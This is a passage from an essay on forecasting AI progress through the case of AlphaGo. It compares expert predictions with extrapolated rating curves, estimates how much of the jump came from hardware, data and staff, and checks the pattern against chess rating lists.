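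The magazine was right, but on weak evidence. Clark and Storkey estimated their network's strength at 4 or 5 kyu, about ten ranks below Zen's best on KGS. "About to fall" also gives no date, so it is hard to say what would have counted against it. Move prediction was a good reason to shorten a forecast based on the flat ratings of 2012 to 2015 and allow for sudden progress, but it did not show that a program would beat a professional within a year, because nobody outside DeepMind had evidence of a strong value network.

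### Little investment and one narrow case

Christiano argues that jumps happen where people have invested little. Zen was mostly the work of one programmer, he pointed out, so a large company had plenty of room to do better. He used the phrase "pull an AlphaGo" for a large lab taking over from an individual programmer. Single projects often make large gains when they discover a trick they had missed, but he expects this to be rare at the frontier of a field where many strong teams compete, because they have already found the easy improvements. He said he did not know in much detail what had happened in board games.

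Yudkowsky answered that a field can attract huge sums overall and still have neglected areas. Someone could spend a billion dollars on one before anyone else had spent a hundred million. So Christiano's rule does little to protect us from surprises unless we know in advance which area will matter.

The two explanations are compatible, since AlphaGo could have improved by recombining methods, and low investment could be why nobody had done so sooner. Later events give some support to both. After DeepMind published its method, Zen's developers got much of the benefit within a year, using far less hardware during games. But they had outside help with hardware, and DeepMind had already paid for the search for a combination that worked.

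Hanson accepts that AlphaGo was a jump but denies that it was an unusual one. In a 2016 reply to Yudkowsky on his blog, he argued that a small team working in secret can sometimes improve one product greatly, while large organisations and whole economies progress more steadily because they add up many such efforts. In his view, a Go program has a narrow range of abilities, like an ordinary software product, so a large advance in Go is little evidence about systems that must do almost everything. He asked those who disagreed to collect data on software projects and show that some kinds of AI advance in unusually big steps.

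He repeated the point in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said AlphaGo was "a lump", but no more out of line than other lumps in seventy years of computing. He added that big ideas usually need many small, complementary ones before they work, which smooths out progress. His evidence was that most innovation consists of small improvements and that a few famous papers receive only a modest share of citations.

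Citations are a poor substitute for measurements of ability, and Hanson gave no figures for the size of past jumps in computing. His claim that AlphaGo was in line with those jumps is therefore an impression, like Yudkowsky's "decade". Hanson's view also doesn't help forecast a single narrow ability, because he thinks large jumps can happen at that level.

### How smooth progress was inside DeepMind

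DeepMind's researchers saw many smaller steps behind what looked to the public like one large jump. Silver and Huang started the project in 2013, according to IT Brew's *where does alphago go now* (2025), so they had worked on it for about two years before the Fan Hui match. DeepMind's tutorial slides label the program in the 2016 paper as version 13 and the one that played Lee Sedol as version 18. AlphaGo gained 595 points between the two matches, or about 120 per version if the numbers count successive versions.

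Chen and colleagues describe some of the steps. They tuned AlphaGo with Bayesian optimisation, an automatic method that builds a statistical model of how settings affect the win rate and uses it to choose which settings to try next. In two rounds before the Lee Sedol match, tuning the search added 94 and 103 Elo points. A better rule for dividing up thinking time won 66.5% of games against a fixed 30 seconds a move, worth about 119 points. If all three gains came after the Fan Hui match and can be added together, they would explain about half of AlphaGo's improvement over the five months between the matches.

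The team also tuned very fast versions of AlphaGo, which played the games used to train later networks. Tuning raised four of these versions by 300, 285, 145 and 129 rating points. Stronger players produced better training data, which helped make the next version stronger. As the value network improved, tuning gave it more weight relative to playouts, and the team eventually dropped playouts altogether. This process required no new inventions, but it did require a team that could keep rebuilding and testing the whole system.

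A typical step of 120 points equals about seven months of progress at Christiano's rate of 200 points a year, so it was not a large discontinuity. But five such steps in five months add up to about seven times that rate. AlphaGo's rating rose steeply through this part of its development, but people outside the project saw only the ratings at the start and end.

Progress may have been less smooth before the Fan Hui match. Answers to two questions raised on Issawiki would help settle whether there was a jump inside DeepMind: how good the company's second-best attempt was, and how many designs the team tried. The reduced versions of AlphaGo give a partial answer, since the program could lose a part and still beat its rivals. However, the team built these versions for testing, and they were not necessarily stages in AlphaGo's development. If the first working value network added close to the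 490 points it was worth in the finished program, DeepMind's own curve had at least one jump equal to about two and a half years' progress.

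## What experts expected, and how their forecasts compare with curves

DeepMind's staff could watch AlphaGo improve long before outsiders could, and the company's head, Demis Hassabis, made a public forecast in a talk in Cambridge on 19 February 2015. The next day, his former Go teacher, Charles Matthews, wrote on the forum Life in 19x19 that Hassabis had announced that Go would be a solved problem in AI terms by about 2016 (Matthews 2015, *Go and AI*). When other members asked what "solved" meant, Matthews said that the wording was his own and that he was sure Hassabis meant the level of Deep Blue in chess. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol thirteen months after the talk.

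Matthews also wrote that DeepMind apparently had a program of about his own level, which was 3 dan on the British scale. Crazy Stone and Zen were already stronger than that, so a rating for DeepMind's program would not have stood out. But Fan Hui was four or five grades above a 3 dan on the European Go Database's scale. If Matthews had the level right, DeepMind closed that gap in less than eight months, a rate of about seven grades a year. The best public programs had never improved by much more than one and a half grades a year. Matthews hadn't yet played the program, so his estimate is only an impression, but even if he was off by two grades, the program improved very fast, and Hassabis could see that as it happened.

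Forum members didn't believe the forecast. One offered to bet a few thousand against it. Another, who thought "solved" should mean knowing all the correct moves, wrote that whoever made such statements didn't know what he was talking about. Some sceptics were well informed. They discussed the paper by Maddison and colleagues from two months before. One described how tree search could take its candidate moves from a neural network, but thought it "a bit of a leap of faith" to expect professional strength from this. He had the right method in mind but couldn't have known how well it was working at DeepMind.

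The best argument for asking experts is that they may know about a new method, a new team or a large budget before it affects any published result, and so before it can appear in a curve. For example, Alex Champandard, a specialist in AI for games, recalled that experts at a game-AI gathering about a year before AlphaGo's win generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another large organisation could speed up progress in Go. They identified the condition that mattered but gave no date.

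At an AI conference in January 2015, Miles Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long it would take to build a superhuman Go program. Bowling said five years at most, and AlphaGo beat Ke Jie a little over two years later. However, Brundage reported both this answer and Champandard's recollection only after DeepMind had announced its win. People are more likely to repeat an old forecast when it has just come true, so some equally confident forecasts that failed may have gone unrecorded. Matthews published his post before the event, so it doesn't have this problem.

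### The ten-year estimate

In 2014, Alan Levinovitz of Wired asked Rémi Coulom, a leading expert on Go programs and the author of Crazy Stone, when a program would beat a professional without a handicap. Coulom said maybe ten years, but added that he didn't like to make predictions. AlphaGo did it in 2015.

The estimate became firmer as other people repeated it. One programmer had qualified it with "maybe", but Big Think, summarizing the Wired article, wrote that "experts predict" at least ten more years of human superiority. DeepMind used almost the same words when it announced AlphaGo in January 2016, though it may have had other experts in mind as well.

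Nobody seems to have systematically surveyed Go specialists in the years before AlphaGo. The nearest thing is a small forum poll, *when do you think computers 9 dan?* (phillip1882, 2015), which opened on 25 June 2015 and let members choose the year computers would reach 9 dan. Of 21 voters, three chose 2020, eight chose 2025, six chose 2030 and four chose 2035 or later. The median answer was 2025, ten years away. Voting closed on 3 October, two days before AlphaGo's first formal game against Fan Hui.

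The poll had faults. The earliest option was 2020, so nobody could vote for a result within the next few years, and members complained that "9 dan" could refer to several scales. One voter chose 2030 partly because he remembered a program beating Cho Chikun with three handicap stones, but yoyoma pointed out that the program had lost that game. Still, the votes suggest that "ten years" fairly described what Go players believed, even if the famous version of that estimate rested on a few quotations.

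Another member declined to name a year. He pointed out that programs had not climbed steadily from 6 kyu to 6 dan, because tree search had brought a sudden gain, followed by years of tuning. He expected programs to need another breakthrough to reach professional level, perhaps a neural network that proposed moves for tree search to choose between, and said it was too early to tell when that would come. DeepMind was then building such a system. His answer can't be scored as a forecast of a date, but a reader who took it seriously would have given more weight to very early and very late dates.

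In *Go-bot, go* (2014), the leading specialists Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto wrote that the best solution they had found was to skip evaluating positions entirely and rely on the statistics of random games. They expected that adding a little Go knowledge to those games would "eventually" let programs match human grandmasters. AlphaGo, however, used a value network to evaluate positions.

### An intuition that beat a calculation

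The same ten-year estimate had been around since at least 2008. Bob Hearn, a researcher at Dartmouth College, put two questions to the computer Go mailing list some months after MoGo beat Kim Myungwan with nine stones in August of that year. Hearn wanted to know how long it would take a program to beat any professional in an even game, and how long to beat the best ones routinely. He included a calculation he had made just after the match:

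1. One of MoGo's programmers had mentioned that doubling the computing power gave a version that won 63% of games against the old one. Hearn took this to be worth half a stone.
2. A gain of one stone would therefore need four times the computing power.
3. If computing power doubled every two years, programs would gain one stone every four years.
4. Kim thought a game at eight stones would be hard, so eight stones remained, and eight times four is 32 years.

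That puts an even game with Kim in 2040. Hearn was surprised it would take so long, because about ten years, or 2018, seemed intuitively reasonable to him. Kim's professional grade was between Fan Hui's and Lee Sedol's, so Hearn's intuition was two or three years too late and his calculation about 25 years too late.

If computing power doubles every 18 months, the estimate falls to 24 years. Hearn noted that he had assumed no improvement in the Monte Carlo method, and guessed that better algorithms might shorten it by about a decade. He also warned that the estimate might be too low, since a gain measured against a weaker copy of the same program might not hold against other opponents.

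Within four years, his first assumption had proved to be the serious mistake. At one stone every four years, programs should have gained less than one stone by March 2012. The handicap fell by five, even though Zen ran on far fewer processor cores than MoGo had used. So in Hearn's case judgement did better than extrapolation, but the extrapolation was of hardware alone, with the software held fixed. A curve of handicap stones would have given him a much better forecast, but he would have had to wait until there were enough results to draw one.

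Forecasters kept giving Hearn's estimate of ten years as the programs improved. In June 2011 a member of yoyoma's forum thread thought that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" off. In March 2012 another member guessed that a program would first beat a professional in an even game in about ten years. Coulom in 2014 and the median voter in 2015 also predicted a wait of about ten years, although programs had gained about five stones in the meantime. These forecasts came from different people answering slightly different questions, so they don't form a proper series. But someone who had predicted a ten-year wait in 2008 and kept to that date would have said three years in 2015. Forecasters often seem to have said "ten years" to mean only that something was possible but not close.

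### Older surveys and Tromp's bet

Forecasts from the 1990s and early 2000s varied much more. Two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, the New York Times reported that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go (reprinted in Wei, *Notch one more for computers*). A month later, players of the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, gave a roughly 60% chance that a computer would become Go champion before 2020. Finney (1997), in *Computers and games*, took these odds to mean that a computer champion was unlikely soon. The players forecast well, since they thought a computer champion somewhat more likely than not and their deadline was about right.

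In December 2002 Toru Omuta, a science reporter for the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun, asked Go programmers in which year a computer would beat the world champion, and why. Andrew Balsa, who had recently published four Go programs, answered about 2025 or later in *When will computer beat GO world champion?* (2002), and did not expect it at all without a breakthrough in AI. His date was at least eight years too late, though he gave it when Go programs were still weak, before they used tree search.

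In an earlier survey, in 1997, Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when programs would reach 1 dan and when they would beat the world champion. John Tromp thought the answers too optimistic and wondered whether people would give the same answers if they had to bet $1,000 on them. He offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted.

Part of the optimism may have come from overestimating how strong the programs already were. Computer-go.info's history of the bet puts the best programs of 1997 at around 1 kyu, one rank below 1 dan. HandTalk's games against the trainee professionals suggest it was only about 6 kyu. If the people Cook asked believed the higher figure, they overestimated the programs by about five ranks.

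Tromp won the bet 4–0 in December 2010 and lost the rerun 3–1 in January 2012. The deadline he had picked thirteen years ahead fell only about a year before a program beat him. But his forecast only ruled out early dates, so it would have been just as correct if programs had needed until 2050.

The details of the bet also affected the result. Tromp rose from 1 kyu to 2 dan between making the bet and playing the match, so the programs faced an opponent two ranks stronger than when the bet was made. Cook couldn't use Zen, the strongest program, because its author had said it would not take part. Zen might have lost in 2010 as well, since it was still only around 1 dan in slower games. The original terms allowed any hardware Cook could bring to the site. The two men later agreed that a $5,000 limit was reasonable, and then that the first two games had to use a computer in the room but later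 ones could use a remote machine.

The table compares the longer-range forecasts with the results. For forecasts about the best human players, the last column uses the Lee Sedol and Ke Jie matches.

| Made | Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | New York Times | computer beats humans | a hundred years or more | 19 to 20 years |
| Aug 1997 | Foresight Exchange players | computer is champion before 2020 | about 60% likely | happened |
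| 1997 | Tromp | program beats him in a match | not before 2011 | Jan 2012 |
| Dec 2002 | Balsa | program beats world champion | about 2025 or later | at least 8 years too late |
| 2008 | Hearn, by intuition | program as strong as Kim | about 2018 | 2 to 3 years too late |
| 2008 | Hearn, by calculation | program as strong as Kim | 2040 | about 25 years too late |
| 2014 | Coulom | even win over a professional | maybe 2024 | about 9 years too late |
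| Jan 2015 | Bowling | superhuman program | by Jan 2020 | within the limit |
| Feb 2015 | Hassabis, as Matthews reported | Deep Blue's level | about 2016 | right |
| June 2015 | 21 forum members | program reaches 9 dan | median 2025 | 8 to 9 years too late |

Most of the wrong forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. Yamashita's extrapolation, which gave 2015, was the only dated forecast of top-level play that was too early.

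### Forecasts over a year or two

Over shorter periods, people also erred by being too optimistic, though their early forecasts were good. Before Tromp's 2010 match, 22 of 36 voters in the forum thread *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010) picked Tromp and seven picked the computer. For the rerun, 24 of 39 voters in *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* picked Zen, and 3–1 was the most common answer. Some of those votes may have come after the match had started, so they deserve less credit. The rerun was also not hard to predict. The American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012) reported that Zen had already reached 4 to 5 dan on KGS, while Tromp's last known rank was 2 dan.

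Forum members were also right in the June 2011 poll on 6 dan. In the March 2012 poll on 7 dan, most voters were far too optimistic. Eleven of the 27 expected a program to hold that rank within a year and another eleven within two, but Zen took almost four years just to reach it.

The voters' comments explain the mistake. One member used the lag between Zen's fast and slow accounts, and assumed steady improvement, to predict a 7 dan program in slower games by September 2012. Another wrote that even two years would be "a major slowdown in progress", and recalled that many people had wrongly expected programs to stall once they reached the dan ranks. yoyoma was surprised that so few voters were doubtful enough to choose the longer periods. His own doubts were growing as the programs improved, but he too had voted for less than two years.

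Some of the doubters had been programmers. In *Provocative Question*, a thread from the same month, Ingo Althofer wrote that several people who worked on tree search had told him one and two years earlier that the method would soon hit a limit. He had believed them, but now that Zen had beaten Takemiya with a four-stone handicap, he was unsure what to expect and wrote that "the heavens for computer go seem to be open". Progress stalled almost at once, and the stall lasted until 2015. The programmers had been right about the limit but a year or two early, and the people who had believed them stopped expecting it just before it arrived.

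Informed observers were too pessimistic in 2010, too optimistic in early 2012, and too pessimistic again by 2015. Each time, they seem to have expected the recent trend to continue. After two years of rapid gains they predicted another promotion within months, and after three flat years they put professional strength a decade away. Many of these forecasts were mental extrapolations from recent results, with no margin of error. They therefore failed where fitted curves did, at the start and end of the stall.

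One member of Althofer's thread based his forecast on the programs' methods rather than the trend. He thought programs would need a new approach to play at a solid professional level, because nobody had yet developed a good function for evaluating positions. He anticipated both the stall and how it ended, at a time when most people were looking only at the rising curve. He gave no date, like the member who declined to name a year in 2015.

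### Experts and extrapolation in other fields

Too few forecasts about Go were recorded to settle whether expert judgment or curve-based forecasting is generally better, but researchers have compared the two in other fields. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, tested both on the costs of six energy technologies. They took probability ranges that experts had given in earlier years, produced ranges for the same technologies from statistical models of past costs, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. Overall, the models did better. But the costs of almost every technology fell faster than either set of forecasts implied, which the researchers attributed partly to policy and market changes across the energy sector. In forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally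 narrower than the models'.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes affected the accuracy of a broad collection of published forecasts. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates, but events predicted by experts were the most likely to happen. The researchers concluded that experts are better at judging whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are better for estimating when.

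That division fits much of the Go record. Schaeffer and his co-authors, Coulom and most forum voters all expected programs to catch up, but most misjudged the date badly. Hassabis is the exception, and he had data on DeepMind's own progress, so he may have been partly extrapolating a private curve.

Kott and Perconti (2018) are more favourable to experts. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, they assessed forecasts from the 1990s of the military technology that would exist by 2020, and judged their overall accuracy to be quite high. Accuracy differed markedly between forecasts about gathering and processing information and those about physical effects, so good results for one kind of technology may not carry over to another. They did not compare the experts with fitted curves, so their results can't show which would have been more accurate. It is also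 easier to predict correctly that a kind of weapon or sensor will exist by 2020 than to predict the year it will first appear.

*Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage 2018) gives a Brier score of 0.22 for Brundage's own predictions about AI. This is the average squared difference between the probability he gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so he did only slightly better than chance. He was most accurate in areas he knew well and where he could extrapolate from numbers. He did worse where he had relied on conversations with a few optimistic experts or on a sense that a field was "hot". An outsider who trusted Hassabis in early 2015 would also have been relying on an optimistic expert.

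All of these studies measure average accuracy over many forecasts, which is of limited help in judging whether a method can predict a single jump. A method can have the better average because it was slightly closer on a hundred gradual changes, yet miss the one sudden change completely. The energy study is the most relevant because progress in its technologies sped up, and both the experts and the models underestimated that progress.

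A single surprise is also weak evidence against a forecaster. Suppose Coulom's "maybe ten years" meant an even chance of a win within ten years, with the same chance each year. The chance of a win within the first year and a half would then have been about 10%, so a reasonable forecast would have looked as bad as his did one time in ten. For Go, we have only one guess, which he gave reluctantly. To tell whether he was unlucky or badly calibrated, we would need probabilities he had recorded in advance for many such events, like those researchers later collected for language-model scores.

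## Whether hardware, data and staff explain the jump

The rating curves for Go programs before AlphaGo mostly showed what one or two people, or a university group, could do with ordinary computers. In February 2016, a month after DeepMind announced its win over Fan Hui, Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that the win was less sudden than it looked, and that people should adjust for hardware, data and effort before judging how much better DeepMind's methods were.

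He had found no other current Go program that used more than about 36 processors. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, though the version that beat Fan Hui was smaller. DeepMind had also collected a large set of human games from KGS, and nobody yet knew how well AlphaGo would have played without those games. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project. The lower figure comes from a remark by David Silver in a video, and the higher one from the paper's author list.

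Brundage concluded that AI has several states of the art at once, such as the best that a small team can do with little computing power and the best that a large team can do with a lot of it. Comparing Crazy Stone with AlphaGo mixes these two. He thought AlphaGo was probably still better than its rivals on equal hardware, but that nobody could tell by how much.

### What a doubling of computing power was worth

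In 2013, Grace reported two experiments on how computing power affects the strength of Go programs. In one, Baudiš and Gailly let the program Pachi play increasing numbers of simulated games per move and measured its rating against another program. In the other, Dailey did much the same with MoGo and a weaker program called FatMan. Each doubling of computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, so a program beat a copy of itself with half the computing power about 65% of the time. The gains shrank as the number of simulations grew. Pachi also gained less from a cluster of separate machines than from one machine with shared memory.

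Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, estimated the effect from historical data instead. For 104 data points from 1990 onwards, they worked out each program's rating from its human opponent's rank and the handicap, then compared it with the computing power the program used. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 246 more Elo points, or about 74 per doubling, and differences in computing power explained 49% of the variation in ratings.

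That figure may be too high, because later programs had better software as well as faster machines, and a fitted line can attribute the effects of better software to hardware. A typical program was also about 400 points above or below the line, so computing power poorly predicted any single program's strength. Some of the hardware figures are doubtful too. In a comparison with Deep Blue, Thompson and colleagues added the processors and graphics chips of DeepMind's largest 2015 set-up to the TPUs of the version that played Lee Sedol.

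### How AlphaGo scaled

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware at two seconds a move. The last column compares each version with Crazy Stone, which ran on 32 processors without graphics chips and had five seconds a move, so the differences are approximate.

| AlphaGo ran on | Processors | Graphics chips | Elo | Lead over Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one machine | 48 | 1 | 2,181 | 252 |
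| one machine | 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 809 |
| one machine | 48 | 4 | 2,850 | 921 |
| one machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 961 |
| many machines | 428 | 64 | 2,937 | 1,008 |
| many machines | 764 | 112 | 3,079 | 1,150 |
| many machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 1,211 |
| many machines | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 1,239 |

Brundage pointed out that AlphaGo with one graphics chip was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone, and that hardware alone took it from amateur to professional level. The table supports both points, but the one-chip version is a misleading baseline. A second chip added 557 points, more than the next 174 chips combined, probably because a single chip couldn't evaluate positions as fast as the search produced them. With two chips, AlphaGo already had two-thirds of the lead over Crazy Stone that it had with 176.

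Going from 8 chips to 176, about four and a half doublings, added 250 points, or 56 per doubling. That is roughly half the rate for Pachi and MoGo. Going from 8 to 64 chips added especially little, perhaps because the 64-chip version ran only 12 searches in parallel, while the one-machine, 8-chip version ran 40.

The graphics chips were useful only because AlphaGo had neural networks to run on them. Silver and colleagues also rated a version with neither a policy network nor a value network, which used the same 48 processors and no graphics chips. It scored 1,457, which is 472 points below Crazy Stone. Its simulated games ran on the processors, so adding graphics chips would not have helped. Any division of the jump into hardware and software shares is partly arbitrary, because each added more strength when combined with the other.

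### The sum

AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui, was 1,211 points above Crazy Stone. We can estimate hardware's share of that gap in three ways. The most cautious is to count only the 250 points that AlphaGo gained by moving from one machine to many. The second is to compare processors, of which Crazy Stone had 32 and AlphaGo had 1,202, or 5.2 doublings. The third is to include graphics chips as well. If we assume that each does as much arithmetic as 150 processors, AlphaGo had about 860 times Crazy Stone's computing power, or 9.8 doublings.

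The earlier trend also has to be corrected for better hardware. Grace estimated that hardware accounted for about half of all progress in Go. At Christiano's rate of 200 points a year, better software alone would then have added about 100 points a year. The last column divides what is left of the jump by that figure.

| What counts as hardware | Doublings | Elo per doubling | Elo from hardware | Elo left | Years of software progress |
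|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one machine to many | 4.5 | 56 | 250 | 961 | 9.6 |
| processors only | 5.2 | 74 | 390 | 820 | 8.2 |
| processors only | 5.2 | 100 | 520 | 690 | 6.9 |
| processors and graphics chips | 9.8 | 74 | 720 | 490 | 4.9 |
| processors and graphics chips | 9.8 | 100 | 980 | 230 | 2.3 |

Without correction, the jump equals about six years of progress at 200 points a year. Correcting for hardware lowers that figure only if hardware accounted for more than half of the jump, or about 600 points. In the first three rows hardware accounted for less, so the correction raises the figure.

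The last two rows are the least believable because they are right only if Crazy Stone could have used graphics chips and the tenth doubling would have helped as much as the first. The hardware used during play probably explains between a fifth and two-fifths of the jump. Christiano's allowance of one stone, or 230 points, is near the bottom of that range.

Two other programs suggest that hardware alone wasn't enough. MoGo had more processor cores in 2008 than AlphaGo had processors, yet it was only about 1 kyu. Its cores were older and it had no neural networks. Facebook's darkfmcts3 is a closer comparison because it combined a policy network with tree search. According to Brundage, its largest version used 64 graphics chips, eight times as many as AlphaGo used on one machine. It still held only 5 dan on KGS. But Brundage also says that only one or two people worked on it, so a lack of staff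 might explain its weakness.

### Hardware used in training

Playing hardware can't explain why AlphaGo kept improving after it beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs and Master used 4. At 56 rating points per doubling of hardware, that cut should have lowered the rating by about 200 points, but Master was rated 1,119 points higher. AlphaGo Zero was stronger still, also with 4 TPUs. Much of the computation now took place during training.

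For the first AlphaGo, DeepMind trained the policy network on 50 graphics chips for about three weeks, improved it through self-play for a day, and trained the value network for a week. That adds up to 1,450 chip-days, or a year on four chips, which agrees with the estimate by Lee and colleagues. The total leaves out failed attempts and the time spent generating the value network's self-play games.

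OpenAI later estimated the computation used in training for well-known AI results, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations a second. OpenAI generally assumed that graphics chips run at a third of their rated speed. By that method, AlphaGo's 1,450 chip-days come to between 2 and 5 petaflop/s-days. Other large projects between 2014 and 2016 used between 0.1 and 10, so the computation for this part of AlphaGo's training was large but not exceptional.

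OpenAI found that training AlphaGo Zero took about 1,700 petaflop/s-days of computation, 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and 350 to 700 times as much as the first AlphaGo. If Lee and colleagues were right that the self-play games alone would have taken four chips more than six years, the ratio to the first AlphaGo falls to between 50 and 100. Either way, training hardware is a much better candidate than playing hardware for explaining the gain from AlphaGo Fan to Zero. But DeepMind changed the network's design at the same time, so these figures can't show how many Elo points each doubling of training computation added.

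### Recorded games and staff

Human games explain less of the jump than Brundage thought they might. DeepMind used 160,000 KGS games between players of 6 to 9 dan, but the network that Maddison and colleagues published in 2014 already predicted expert moves almost as well as AlphaGo's. AlphaGo Zero later beat every earlier version of AlphaGo without using any human games.

For the value network, DeepMind's advantage in data was an advantage in hardware, because rivals were short of self-play games, which take computing power to produce. A value network that DeepMind trained on the KGS games largely memorised who had won each one. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. After training on self-play games, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234, so the estimates were nearly as good for new positions as for old ones.

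Staff is the hardest input to measure. Grace notes that even when one person writes a program, outsiders don't know how long it takes or how many of the ideas are other people's. She lists nine Go programs by individuals or pairs, including Zen and Crazy Stone, and five by university groups, including MoGo and Fuego. Larger teams didn't reliably produce stronger programs. In DeepMind's tournament, Fuego was almost 800 points below Crazy Stone.

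DeepMind's team was much larger than these groups, and Silver and Huang were already experts on computer Go. This very likely helped. But nobody has measured how many Elo points each developer adds, so anyone could explain away any jump by crediting staff with whatever hardware and data don't account for.

### Could anyone have seen the spending coming?

Even if hardware, data and staff explained the whole jump, a forecaster in 2014 could not have inferred Google's plans from a rating curve. Past growth in training computation would not have helped much either. OpenAI found that the computation used to train leading AI systems doubled about every two years until 2012, and every 3.4 months after that. It attributed the faster growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. But OpenAI worked this out after AlphaGo Zero, the end point of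 its trend. A forecaster using the older rate in 2014 would have expected computation to double only once over the next two years.

Brundage replies that it "should always have been possible to anticipate some improvement" beyond the trend if someone put in much more effort, data and hardware. There were public signs that this might happen. Google had bought DeepMind in January 2014, and DeepMind was known for a program that learned to play Atari video games. By the end of that year, its staff had also published work on Go.

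These signs were reason to expect some improvement, but they gave little indication of its size or date. DeepMind visibly had money and an interest in games, but that didn't show it would keep a large team on Go until it beat a professional. Brundage also suggested that if the same project had started 10 or 20 years later, better hardware might have taken it from amateur to superhuman play in one leap. If so, the size of a jump depends on how long a field goes without serious investment, and its date on when a company decides to invest.

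### Forecasts that name their inputs

Brundage wanted forecasters to give a range of likely progress for each level of effort, data and hardware. For Go in September 2015, the forecast for small teams with ordinary computers would have come from the handicap record and put even games against top professionals between 2016 and 2023.

A forecaster could also have estimated how strong an existing program would be on a cluster the size of Google's. Five doublings of hardware at 50 to 100 points each would have added 250 to 500 points. Judged by its results against people, Crazy Stone was about 700 points below Fan Hui, so on the cluster it would have been 200 to 450 points below him, with an expected win rate of 7% to 24%. Buying hardware for the old methods would therefore probably not have been enough to beat him.

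Forecasters needed to predict what a large team with neural networks and a cluster would achieve, and they had no record to base this on. They could still have estimated rough probabilities. In an invented example, someone in 2014 gives a 30% chance that a large company is working seriously on Go. If one is, it has a 30% chance of beating a professional within a year, and if not, the chance that anyone does so is 3%. The total is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.03, or about 11%. After Hassabis's talk in February 2015, the chance that a large effort existed might have risen to 90%, which brings the total to about 27%. That would have been a far better forecast than one extrapolated from a flat curve, although the 30% chance of success is a guess.

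Forecasting was easier once DeepMind had published its hardware figures. Before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage plotted AlphaGo's rating against its number of graphics chips and extended the line from two seconds a move to the equivalent of five minutes. That is 150 times as much computation, or 7.2 doublings. At 56 rating points per doubling, the version that beat Fan Hui would rise to about 3,540, slightly above Lee Sedol's 3,525. Brundage read about 3,500 off his own chart. He also expected better algorithms and considered Hassabis's confidence, and he gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning.

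He was right about the result, but extra thinking time may not have been enough. The last step in DeepMind's table, from 176 chips to 280, added only about 42 points per doubling. At that rate, extra thinking time would have left AlphaGo about 80 points below Lee. DeepMind had meanwhile improved the program itself, which gained almost 600 points in tests with only a few seconds per move.

A forecast that leaves out the inputs can also look better than it was. In early 2017, Brundage extended the trend in AI scores on Atari games. He gave an 80% chance that the best system's median score would be between 300% and 500% by the end of the year, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a professional game tester. A system named Ape-X reached 434%, so he counted the forecast as correct. But Ape-X used far more computing power than earlier systems, and the best comparable result he knew of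 with resources like those of 2016 was 223%. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist he consulted, said the forecast would have failed on equal computing power. The Atari trend held because researchers kept using more computing power, while Go programs rose above their trend when DeepMind increased the inputs much faster than anyone had before.

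## Chess, shogi and other games

If large jumps are common in game programs, AlphaGo's needs no special explanation. Chess is the best place to check because its record is longer and cleaner than Go's. From 1984 to 2023, the Swedish Chess Computer Association played programs against one another at tournament speed on standard machines and published their Elo ratings. The ratings drew on thousands of games, and in 2000 the association tied them to human ratings by having programs play people.

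Grace found that the best rating on the Swedish list rose fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, by about 50 points a year. AI Impacts thought only one departure from this trend worth mentioning, a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress.

The list would also have supported a good forecast. At the end of 2000, the best program was rated 2,607, and the top rating had risen by 52 points a year since 1985. Garry Kasparov's record rating was 2,851, which was 244 points higher, so extending the trend would have predicted that a program would reach it in September 2005. The first program to pass it was Rybka 1.2, with 2,902 in June 2006. Starting the trend in a different year would have changed the forecast little, to March 2006 with a 1990 start or January 2005 with a 1995 start. In Go, a similar choice of dates moved the forecast by almost nine years.

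AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a 1957 chess program at about 800 points, the level of a human beginner. Programs therefore took 49 years to climb from beginner level to above the best human.

### The jump of 2008

Rybka 2.3.1 led the Swedish list at the end of 2007 with 2,935 points. A year later Deep Rybka 3 led it with 3,238, a gain of 303. The average gain since 1984 had been 57 points a year, so this was 5.3 years of progress in one year, a discontinuity of a little over four years.

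In a 2017 review of progress in several fields of AI, the blogger srconstantin attributed the jump to hardware. The association had tested the leading programs on the same type of PC since 2001, but in 2008 it moved some of them to a machine with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. Rybka 3 joined the list at the same time, so the Swedish figures alone don't show how much of the jump came from the hardware and how much from Rybka 3.

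Grace notes that the average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points from the change of machine, which leaves about 180 of the 303 points for Rybka's better software. Grace also looked at two other rating lists, CCRL and CEGT, which kept their hardware the same that year and still showed a jump when Rybka 3 arrived. Their jumps were roughly 120 points smaller than the Swedish one, which matches the first estimate of the hardware's effect.

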